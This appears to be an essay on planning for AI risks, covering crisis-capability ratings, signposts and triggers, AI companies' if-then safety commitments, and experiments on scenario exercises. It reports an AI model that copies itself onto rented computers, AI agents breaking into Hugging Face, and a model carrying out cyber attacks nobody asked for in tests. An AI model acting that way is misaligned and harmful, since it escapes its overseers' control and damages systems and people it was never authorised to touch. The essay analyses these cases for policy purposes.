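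Anyone filling in the loss table above could make the same mistake. The loss of 100 for waiting depends on what the government would do after an incident. A frightened parliament might pass a bad licensing law in a week. Officials tend to leave their own future behaviour out of their scenarios, though they know more about it than about superintelligence.

These are RAND's accounts of its own work for clients, and the improvement in the water plan was measured by counting computer runs, not by results in real dry years. The method also suits water better than AI. Hydrologists can estimate how much a 10 per cent fall in rain would reduce the water in an aquifer, but nobody has a comparable model of how much a licensing law would reduce the damage from a rogue AI agent. For now, any scores in a table about AI have to come from people's judgement.

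### A pilot for AI crises

In their August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues tried to make that judgement more systematic. They sampled scenarios for four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological attacks and in cyber attacks. They then listed 65 "capabilities", or things a government might need to be able to do. Each capability pairs an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means stopping people or programs from using a model that is already in service.

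The raters put each capability through three yes-or-no gates, then score it on two three-point scales. One situation they mention is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. The last column of this table gives an invented rating for cutting off those computers.

| Criterion | What the rater asks | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (gate) | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes |
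| Deployable (gate) | Could a competent government do it in time without having prepared? | No, because no agency may order a cloud company to disconnect a customer |
| Necessary (gate) | Would the response fail without it? | Yes, because the copy would keep running |
| Effectiveness (1 to 3) | How much would it change the outcome? | 3, because it stops the copy |
| Externalities (1 to 3) | How much harm would the action itself do? | 2, because other customers lose service for some days |

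The raters then give a capability one "no-regret" point for every scenario in which it is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for externalities. Cutting off the computers would earn a point here. The raters can also apply other rules to the same ratings, such as counting only capabilities with an effectiveness of 3 or only those with no substitute.

The name is a little misleading because the rule doesn't measure regret, which would mean comparing each capability with the best alternative in the same scenario. It also leaves out price, since any action whose only drawbacks are the money and effort it takes gets the lowest score for externalities. A list of telephone numbers and a billion-euro emergency computing centre could therefore get the same score. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their ratings rank priorities but don't set a budget.

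Mobilising public institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive capabilities. Under that rule, containing deployment ranked first, helping in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions helped in 4 per cent. The researchers suggest that if the order stays this stable in a full study, a government could start preparing before agreeing on how much risk to tolerate.

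The stability of the ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five rules count a capability once its effectiveness reaches 2 and were therefore likely to favour the same capabilities. The only rule with a higher threshold changed the order. A government that mainly wants to stop a crisis might still need different capabilities from one that wants to be moderately useful in as many crises as possible.

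The pilot also estimated the gap between what the response called for and what a competent government could do without preparation. The gap was 62 per cent in the loss-of-control scenarios and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing agencies could take on some of the work. This difference is plausible because most countries have a public health service, but few have anyone responsible for shutting down a runaway AI agent.

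In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of 13 capabilities indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of them might in effect have none. They may be right, but a finance ministry can't use a list on which nearly everything is indispensable to decide what to fund first. The high count could also mean that the raters called capabilities "necessary" too readily.

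All these figures come from a small sample. The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the raters were the same researchers who had chosen the scenarios and capabilities. The full grid would have about 1,800 pairs of scenario and capability, with up to five judgements for each. The team calls its numbers illustrative and treats the ranking as tentative. It checked its scenarios against the five British worlds for 2030 and judged that each scenario could happen in at least two of them. Few fitted Slow Burn, the world in which AI improves least, so the results would be less useful to officials who expect that world.

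The paper's most useful advice doesn't depend on the ratings. The researchers recommend that governments name a lead agency for each type of crisis in advance and check which contacts they have at AI companies and in allied governments. Both steps cost little, and RAND's players asked for similar things. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what a government should have ready but not when to invest in it.

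### Signposts, triggers and lead times

Planners use signposts and triggers to decide when to act. A signpost is an observable sign that events are moving towards one scenario rather than another. A trigger is a signpost value, fixed in advance, at which a named body must act or review its plan. The Californian agency's signpost was the gap between supply and demand, and its trigger was the size of gap at which it had to act.

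The government in the worked example would want to replace its response team with licensing if the chance of a serious incident rose above 57 per cent. It can't observe that chance, so it needs a signpost that would rise with it. One candidate is the number of times each quarter that AI agents enter computer systems without permission.

Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review of AGI forecasts, give two examples of triggers. They say planners should revise the assumptions behind their scenarios of slow progress if AI systems show that they can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research.

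The software trigger is harder to apply than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours in METR's tests, which is about as much as they can measure. A project of two working weeks takes 80 hours, five times that limit, so these tests couldn't show that AI had reached the trigger. A planner would also have to decide how often the AI must succeed.

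A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. If a capability grows exponentially with doubling time d, and the response takes a time L to put in place, the planner should start when the time horizon reaches

H(start) = H(needed) ÷ 2^(L/d)

Suppose the government wants licensing in force by the time AI can handle 80-hour projects, and the law will take 18 months. The three doubling times used earlier for METR's measure give these starting points.

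| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Horizon at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 71-fold | about 1 hour |
| 4 months | about 23-fold | about 3.5 hours |
| 196 days | about 7-fold | about 11.5 hours |

The best models passed all three values some time ago. A government in this position should already be drafting its law. If it waited until models could complete two-week projects, it would be 18 months late. It could also shorten its response by drafting the law now and leaving only a three-month vote for later. At a four-month doubling time, it could then wait until the horizon reaches about 48 hours before asking parliament to decide. Drafting costs little and doesn't commit anyone to passing the law, so it makes sense even to people who doubt that the trend will last.

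Different policies also need different signposts. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, before anyone sells them, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs in the labour market. But they add that unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to build, so a government has to set them up before they are needed.

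Signposts also become outdated. When the RAND team assessed progress in early 2026, the best models were still well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the team included such tests among its indicators of reasoning ability. By September, QbitAI reported, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the hardest tier, and Epoch AI had declared that tier saturated. A committee that checked the indicator once a year could have found models well below expert level at one meeting and the test no longer useful by the next.

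In the same review, the RAND team recommends triggers but warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They argue that AI has already passed many milestones that would once have seemed astonishing, such as professional examinations, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance and disagree about what it means once it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. The team therefore prefers triggers that start a reassessment.

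This advice is sound when the right response is unclear, but its evidence also supports the opposite view. No government had promised to act when an AI passed a bar exam, so the lack of a response doesn't show that commitments fail and may instead show what happens without them. A reasonable compromise is to require a review but leave its outcome open, with a named minister who must publish an answer within, say, 60 days.

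### Has AI automated half of AI research?

The second RAND trigger is easier to compare with a real figure. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, which at first sight is about halfway to RAND's 50 per cent.

The figure comes from Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated it was.

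The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the top three levels. At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, such an AI could spot a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

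RAND's trigger refers to research that AI has "substantially automated", but the review doesn't define the phrase. Anthropic's figures support very different conclusions depending on what level of automation counts as substantial.

| Reading of "substantially automated" | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 | Above 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI at least collaborates (AL3 and above) | Over 90 per cent | Yes |
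| AI at least leads (AL4 and above) | 26 per cent | No |
| AI works alone (AL5) | None | No |

AL4 seems closest to the ordinary meaning of the words, so the trigger has probably not been met. But officials could cite one row to justify declaring an emergency and another to justify doing nothing.

Another difference is that RAND's trigger concerns AI research in general, while Anthropic measured one company that builds and sells the tool and probably uses it more than most. Anthropic also counted engineering, which is easier to hand over to AI than the choice of what to study. And a laboratory might move only a little faster if AI took over three-quarters of its tasks but the remaining quarter took up most of the researchers' time.

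A company can rate its own AI with little harm while the figure is only for information. But if 50 per cent triggered an inspection or a pause, every company would have a reason to decide that its AI was merely "collaborating". Anthropic has said that it will bring in independent evaluators to monitor key measures, which would help. Before using the figure as a trigger, a regulator should give the same few hundred task records to raters from outside the company and see whether they get a result near 26 per cent.

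The speed of the change matters more for planning than the exact level. Even allowing for generous ratings, the share rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. A government that checked this signpost every January would have seen nothing notable in its 2026 review.

### When the trigger binds the company that sets it

AI companies have written triggers for themselves, which policy researchers call "if-then commitments". A company begins with a scenario it fears, such as criminals using its model to shut down a power grid. It works out what ability the model would need for this to happen and sets a threshold for that ability (the "if"). It then states which safeguards it will add, or what it will stop doing, once tests show that a model has reached the threshold (the "then"). The main attraction, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, is that nobody has to predict when a model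 will reach the threshold.

In OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, the highest level of cyber ability is "Critical". According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026), a model at this level could find unknown weaknesses in well-defended critical systems, write working exploits for them, and carry out a sophisticated operation with little or no human help. It could also plan the operation itself from a broad goal.

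OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in early August 2026, when it warned that the model might have reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Acting when a model may have crossed a threshold is good design, because a company that waits for proof may have to run the dangerous model for weeks to get it.

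Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. Many research projects on Astra and on cybersecurity were still on hold in the middle of the month, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It's hard to say how much of this response was due to the threshold alone. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only a month earlier, though the company said that its changes were not solely a response to the breach. A firm with no framework might also have tightened its security after such an embarrassment.

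The threshold didn't keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and AFP reported that OpenAI began to release it two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The framework allowed the release because, as Help Net Security describes it, OpenAI can respond to an unacceptable risk either by delaying a model or by adding safeguards until the risk is lower. A company with customers waiting will usually prefer to add safeguards.

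OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during those weeks. It had a fair reason, since much of the text dated from 2023 and the company had learned a lot since then. But OpenAI itself wrote the rule, tested the model, judged the result and revised the rule as the model approached the limit. Outsiders had little chance to object before the release. The UK AI Security Institute turned off the pre-release model's cyber safeguards and found that the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The Next Web described these tests on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale.

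Still, commercial pressure doesn't always win, as OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows.

Anthropic removed a trigger from its Responsible Scaling Policy before it could take effect. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Mengesha and colleagues note that any slowdown under the policy now depends on verifiable measures by rivals.

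Anthropic has defended this position since. In June, it argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. Fortune described this as unlikely because the companies were racing each other and three of them were preparing stock market listings.

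The argument has some force because a careful company that stops for six months can lose customers to a careless one, and the public may then face the same danger from a model with weaker safeguards. That depends on whether the company that stops is more careful than its rivals and whether they would carry on regardless. But every company can believe that it is the careful one and that its rivals would carry on, and if they all believe this, none will pause. A promise to stop when rivals stop also needs someone who can check that they have, and Mengesha and colleagues see no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed even its own threshold.

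Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, which shows that a company can stop without having promised to. But the pledge had given governments and competitors something to plan around, and a voluntary pause after an accident doesn't replace that.

The Californian water agency had no rival that would take its customers if it spent money on recycling, and anyone could check its calculations. An AI company that follows its trigger, by contrast, has to give up revenue based on its own test results, when the model is most valuable. Governments can change that by applying one threshold to every developer and having someone else do the measuring. They would also need an agency that could act on the results. California has had a reporting law for AI developers since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, but Mengesha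 and colleagues warn that such laws depend on a recipient able to trace, contain and repair whatever the companies report.

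## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

The loss estimates and ratings in these methods come from people's judgement, so it matters how scenarios affect that judgement. Researchers can study this by comparing people's judgements before and after they use scenarios, or by comparing people who use them with people who don't. They can learn less from the success stories that supporters of scenario planning often cite. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that a scenario about a deregulated, global market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to buy a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001, but nobody knows whether they would have bought it anyway.

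### Freight experts and 30-year investments

The most realistic experiments took place in American transport planning. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. Each host wanted advice on investments, such as highways and rail lines, to meet freight needs over the next 30 years. Each invited company heads, transport executives, government planners and other experts, and told them their views would inform its plans.

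A few days beforehand, the experts filled in a questionnaire about what the agency should do. For the first two workshops, they said whether it should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of shippers, carriers and planners in each group. In the morning, each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed what the region would need in that future, and voted with poker chips. Each member divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. The experts then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, everyone watched all the scenario videos, heard how the other groups had voted, and looked for investments that did well in most or all of the scenarios. They answered the questionnaire once more at the end.

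Experts at the state transport department changed their recommendation, or their confidence in it, between the first and last questionnaires in 189 of 343 cases (55 per cent). Experts at the port did so in 198 of 285 cases (69 per cent), but their average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certainty. At the transport department, experts were "highly certain" 158 times before the workshop and 157 times after it. Experts became surer of some investments and less sure of others, and the changes cancelled out.

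The agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited, so they had no control group, and nobody can say how many answers would have changed without the scenarios. People who answer the same questions twice in a week often give slightly different answers. Such small differences might partly explain why more answers changed at the port, where experts chose from seven levels of confidence instead of four.

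The direction of the changes is better evidence. After working with a single scenario, the port's experts changed 62 judgements about investments that their group had voted useful in that scenario, and 63 per cent of those changes were favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. For investments voted wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Careless answering wouldn't produce this pattern. The experts seem to have moved towards whatever suited the future they had been given, although in about a third of these cases they moved the other way. Persuasive colleagues may explain some of the movement, since the experts had just debated the investments together and cast the votes that defined "useful".

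Experts were less likely to change judgements they had been completely sure of. In both workshops, they changed only about 36 per cent of these judgements after one scenario, compared with 56 and 71 per cent of judgements overall. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the study design could partly explain this, because someone who is already certain that a project is right can't become more favourable to it.

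At the federal agency, the researchers asked 27 experts to choose one of four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside for that kind of infrastructure. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent after seeing several scenarios. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

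This result is encouraging but less certain than it looks from the statistics. The researchers' test treated 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people. The researchers also described in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, so some experts may have guessed what the organisers hoped to see. A flexible choice isn't always better, because keeping options open can cost money and take time. The exercise may also have been partly redundant. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that many experts stayed with specific projects because American infrastructure was in such poor condition that it needed work in any future.

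A government that shows its officials only one scenario about AI should expect a similar effect. Officials who spend a morning on a scenario of very rapid progress will probably favour policies suited to it more than they did before, but that wouldn't be evidence that such progress is coming.

### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three earlier experiments on scenarios and managerial judgement, all with students. Two of them seemed to give contradictory results about confidence.

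In 1993, Paul Schoemaker published experiments in which MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, and gave a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they became less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found the opposite. They gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast things like Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Students who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts, and those who had read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who had read one.

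Kuhn and Sniezek, unlike Schoemaker, had a control group, so their result is better evidence that the scenarios caused the change. The participants also differed. Schoemaker's students had chosen issues they knew something about, while Kuhn and Sniezek's were psychology undergraduates, few of whom would have studied murder rates. People who know little about a subject may feel they understand it after reading a page of plausible reasons.

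The two experiments also measured different things. A range shows which outcomes a person considers possible, while a confidence rating shows how good she thinks her forecast is. Suppose a student forecasts 500 murders a year, gives a range of 400 to 600, and rates her confidence at 5 out of 10. After reading about a new drug trade and a new policing method, she might widen the range to 200 to 900 but raise her rating to 7, because she feels she now understands what drives the number. Schoemaker, who used ranges, would have recorded a fall in confidence even though her rating rose. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both and found that the number and type of scenarios affected the students' uncertainty, although a second scenario did not reduce their confidence.

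The freight experts, by contrast, rated their confidence in a recommendation. An expert can become surer that a port needs a deeper channel while becoming less sure how much cargo will pass through it. An organiser who wants to know whether an exercise has made people more cautious should therefore ask for ranges as well as confidence ratings. If she asks only how confident people feel, she may mistake the effect of reading a story for learning.

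The third experiment was about framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently when they are worded differently. An official with this bias might support a retraining scheme that "finds work for 70 per cent" of its students and reject one that "fails 30 per cent". Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the bias. They also found that it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but this finding is weaker because, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions, and people may think highly of a decision because they worked hard on it.

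### How Canada's future added up to 158 per cent

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. Extra detail makes a story feel more likely than it is, which can help overconfident managers take seriously a future they would otherwise dismiss. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how scenarios affect people who are not especially overconfident.

Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes were generally better forecasters. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes how Tetlock put some of the experts through a scenario exercise on whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec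 might have left. Their first probabilities added up to 100 per cent, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into many specific paths, which combined election victories for the separatists, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The experts' probabilities for these paths added up to 158 per cent on average, and the foxes' added up to 209 per cent.

Each path seems more likely when described in detail, because the details supply reasons why it could happen. While an expert thinks about Quebec leaving and Alberta turning towards the United States, she isn't thinking about all the ways Canada could stay together. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Tetlock wrote that it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". When the expert moves on to the next path, she raises her estimate of its probability too, without lowering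 her estimate for the last one.

Exercises often end by asking people to adjust their figures until they add up to 100 per cent. This makes the figures consistent but doesn't necessarily restore the original judgement. Suppose an expert initially puts the chance that Canada will break up at 25 per cent. The total of 158 in this table is Tetlock's average, but the other numbers are invented.

| Outcome | First estimate | Sum of the separate paths | Scaled back to 100 |
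|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 75 | 80 | 51 |
| Canada breaks up | 25 | 78 | 49 |
| Total | 100 | 158 | 100 |

The last column divides each sum by 1.58. The total is now correct, but the chance of a break-up has nearly doubled, because the exercise described more ways Canada could break up than ways it could survive. A common measure of forecasting error squares the probability given to an event that didn't happen. By that measure, the expert's error about quadruples, from 0.25² = 0.06 to 0.49² = 0.24.

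Collins reports that considering scenarios reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level, even after the foxes had made their probabilities add up. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, another account of the book, adds that the hedgehogs' scores didn't change, because they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories. According to Econlib, foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. Experts may be better at thinking of reasons why each scenario could happen.

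The fall in accuracy is less conclusive than the faulty totals, because a total of 158 per cent would have been wrong whatever happened. Tetlock used only two subjects, Canada and the Japanese economy, and Canada's survival doesn't show how likely a break-up was. Quebec voted to stay in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who raised her estimate of a break-up may have had good reason.

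Officials who work on AI have reason to be careful with long scenarios such as *AI 2027*. Readers may find such a story more believable with every step, even though each step makes the whole story less likely, as the ten-step example shows. People who read widely and keep an open mind may be the most susceptible to this effect, and they are the people a government would most want to take part.

### The defence that scenarios are not forecasts

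Many practitioners would say that Tetlock tested scenarios for something they were never meant to do. Arie de Geus, a former Shell planner, described the purpose as "changing minds, not making plans". The British government assigned no likelihoods to its AI scenarios for 2030. On this view, someone who forms faulty probability estimates from scenarios has misunderstood the exercise, and a planner should look for policies that work in all the scenarios.

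This is a good reply when a robust option exists. In the earlier example of a government preparing for AI accidents, the response team was the best choice whether the chance of a serious incident was 8 per cent or 50 per cent, so an exercise that raised an official's estimate from 15 to 25 per cent would have done no harm.

But governments also have to decide which dangers to spend money on, and they can't do that without some view of how likely each one is. If a programme prevents the damage from one kind of incident, it is worth its cost only when the chance of that incident is above a break-even value:

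break-even chance = cost of the programme ÷ damage it would prevent

A programme that costs €10 million and would prevent €200 million of damage breaks even if the damage has a 5 per cent chance of occurring without it. An official who puts the chance at 4 per cent should turn the programme down. If a vivid scenario inflates her estimate by the same proportion as in Tetlock's exercise, it rises to 6.3 per cent and she approves the money. Her decision depends on her estimate even if she never writes it down.

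Scenario exercises distort how a government ranks risks when one danger gets a video and a day's discussion while another gets a line in a table. A ministry that held a tabletop exercise on rogue AI agents, but none on a failure at its main cloud provider, could easily end up with the wrong priorities, even if no one in the exercise mentioned a probability. If an exercise made every risk seem larger by the same proportion, the government would spend too much in total but still rank the risks correctly.

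Some researchers want to combine scenarios with forecasts. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes laying out alternative futures in scenarios and estimating how likely the events in them are, so that policymakers can decide what to prepare for first. This seems sensible as long as the vivid stories in the scenarios don't influence the forecasts. A government could reduce that risk by getting its probabilities from people who haven't taken part in the scenario exercise.

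### Keeping vivid stories in proportion

The simplest precaution is to ask participants for probabilities before and after the exercise. Without a first estimate, nobody would know that the foxes had become less accurate. Participants who change an estimate can then explain what they learned. For example, learning that the benefits agency has no backup system is a good reason to raise the estimated chance of a long failure. It is not enough that such a failure now seems more real to them.

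Requiring the figures to add up to 100 per cent also helps, but it works better from the top down. The expert in the table could keep her 25 per cent for a break-up and divide it among the paths that lead there. If she thought 25 per cent was too low, she could raise it only by taking the same amount from the chance that Canada stays together.

Forecasters can quickly learn that the probabilities of all options must add up to 100 per cent. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a project that gave its forecasters less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught this rule, along with how to question assumptions and consider best and worst cases. Collins calls the training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement, though this doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

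Researchers disagree about whether it also helps to make people judge every possible outcome. Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the range of possible answers into intervals and asked people how likely each interval was to contain the true one. In three experiments, this made people less overconfident, and the benefit carried over to later questions in the usual format. But Hu and Simmons (2019) argued that flaws in earlier experiments had made the results hard to interpret. In ten studies of their own, people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, and giving a probability for every outcome usually made them more overconfident. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite, which makes the result more credible. They think the task reinforced what people already believed. An organiser can still use a full list of probabilities to catch totals above 100 per cent, but can't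 rely on it to reduce overconfidence.

Using several scenarios keeps people from being swayed by a single story, but each scenario can affect how they judge the others. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming a best or worst case came true. Their forecasts for one case depended on whether they had also seen the opposite case, which shouldn't have mattered because it described a different future. Similarly, a modest slowdown in AI might look like a collapse to officials who have just read about a boom. Organisers can reduce this effect by collecting judgements on each scenario before showing people the others, as Phadnis and colleagues did in their morning sessions.

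The introduction to a workshop can also bias the result. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students. Starting with a real but one-sided view of the business environment could greatly change how participants saw the future and which scenarios they developed. The head of an AI company or a well-known critic of the industry might therefore be a poor choice of opening speaker.

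Organisers can measure some of these effects by assigning participants to scenarios at random. If participants choose their own, those who already fear rapid progress may choose the scenario about it, and organisers won't be able to separate the scenario's effect from participants' existing opinions.

### The state of the evidence

Reviewers of scenario research mostly complain that little of it tests anything. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, found high practical relevance but low rigour. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, say that most publications explain how to run an exercise and assert that it works, but rarely give sound evidence for the features they recommend. Pusingha, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging lessons on how participatory scenario planning can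 support sustainable land management*, reviewed 46 papers on exercises about land and climate and called their effectiveness "underexplored". These critics study scenario planning themselves and have little to gain from belittling it.

Wright, O'Brien and colleagues conclude in *Scenario Planning and Foresight*, their introduction to 16 papers, that foresight tools can improve managers' mental models and challenge business as usual, but can also narrow what managers expect. The experiments support both conclusions. The federal agency's experts became more open to flexible strategies, while the port's experts shifted towards whatever suited their own scenario.

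None of the experiments described here concerned AI policy. Their results may carry over, but the effects could be much larger or smaller. The freight experts knew their industry well and rarely changed the judgements they were surest of. Many officials are new to AI and have fewer firm opinions about it, so a single scenario might influence them more. People who have long been enthusiastic or sceptical about AI might barely change their views.

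A government could test this cheaply on its own staff. It could randomly assign 90 officials to read the Take-Off scenario, the Slow Burn scenario or a plain briefing of the same length with current statistics on AI. Before and after reading, the officials would estimate the chance of a serious AI incident within three years and rank the same five policies. Neither scenario includes an estimate of its own likelihood, so if the Take-Off readers raised their estimates much more than the others did, the organisers would have good reason to suspect that the vivid story was responsible. They could then show everyone all three documents and ask again. If the groups still disagreed, the document each official read first would still be influencing their advice to the minister.

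## Whether scenario exercises change what institutions do

An exercise can change the judgement of everyone who takes part without changing what the institution does. For a finding to lead to action, someone has to be responsible for acting on it by a deadline and have the authority and money to do so. Someone else then has to check that it was done.

Suppose a tabletop exercise shows that no agency has the authority to order a cloud company to disconnect a customer whose servers are running a rogue AI agent. The organisers could recommend that "government should strengthen its powers over computing infrastructure", but nobody would be at fault if nothing changed. A usable recommendation would be more specific, as in this invented example.

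| Step | What the plan has to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named post | The interior ministry's director of cyber security |
| Authority | The legal power or vote required | A clause in the communications bill due in March |
| Money | A sum and the budget it comes from | €3 million a year for a duty team, from the ministry's existing budget |
| Deadline | A date for the first step | A draft clause on the minister's desk by 30 November |
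| Later check | An outside body and a test | The audit office calls the duty team unannounced and asks it to disconnect a test server |

### What the reviews found

Few researchers have studied whether scenario exercises change what institutions do. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenario work and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about its benefits. Only one study examined organisations' performance. It found that firms using scenarios in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. This correlation may arise because profitable firms can more easily afford planners. The review found no study that had gone back to organisations years later to test whether scenario analysis had led them to more robust strategies.

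The reviewers came from RAND and its European branch, and one of them, Robert Lempert, had helped develop robust decision making, so they had little reason to play down the benefits of scenarios. Their review was a quick survey and is 17 years old, but later work is no more reassuring. Oliver (2023) lists among the field's known problems that evidence of organisations putting scenario work into practice "remains tenuous". Gökmen (2022), in *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry*, found support for several of the hoped-for benefits but also some undesirable effects on users. Because an organisation follows only one strategy at a time, researchers can rarely see what it would have done without the exercise, so none of this shows that scenarios fail.

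Governments face extra obstacles. According to the European Environment Agency, a public exercise often has no single client, because many departments have a stake and their aims conflict. A scenario about AI and job losses concerns the labour, finance and education ministries, and each can wait for the others to act. The agency's review also cites research showing that managers may reject a scenario if it describes a threat they can do nothing about. Officials in a small country might also reject a scenario about superintelligence built abroad, unless it includes something their government could do.

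Frith and Tapinos asked how scenario planning works, but not whether it does. They drew on the literature to identify eight conditions that help it change how participants think. Participants should feel uncertain about the future, come from varied backgrounds, have suitable personality traits, such as openness to new ideas, and feel safe to disagree. The organisation should be willing to learn, its leaders should support the work, and the exercise should have enough time and be part of a continuing process. They found little evidence that a continuing process helps, partly because few studies follow an organisation for long.

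Frith also ran three workshops in England's National Health Service. One probably achieved less than it could have because participants saw it partly as a way to reassure others about existing plans, and because their organisation was unstable at the time. In a survey afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they agreed, for example, that the contrasting scenarios had "broadened my view of what is plausible". People who have just spent a day with a friendly facilitator may agree out of politeness.

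The synthesis covers only people who attended a workshop, not managers who read the report. This gap is serious for governments, because the minister who controls the budget usually sees only a summary. The eight conditions can help an organiser plan a better workshop, but they don't cover what to do afterwards.

### Climate scenarios as a reporting duty

A government can make organisations run scenario exercises, but it's much harder to make them use the results. The study by Wade and colleagues mentioned earlier covered 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. As Chermack and colleagues summarise it, most of the companies gave little detail on how they had built their scenarios, what they had assumed or how the results had informed their strategy. They also used different temperature projections and reference data, so investors couldn't easily compare them,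 and a company could pick the future that made it look best. Some relied on outside consultants, who may have learned more from the work than the managers did.

Australia has since completed its first year of mandatory climate reports. *Finity flags inconsistencies in first mandatory climate reports* (Insurance Business) describes a review of 26 organisations, 24 of which had used scenarios to identify risks and opportunities, although the reporting standard didn't require scenarios for that purpose. Most used more than the minimum of two scenarios, but some treated five years as the long term, which is short in the life of a mine or a power station. *Early climate disclosures lack quantification and strategy, analysis finds* (Partis, 2026) reports on a separate review of 33 disclosures. Most of these companies declared serious climate risks, but few put a financial figure on them or had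 a strong strategy to deal with them.

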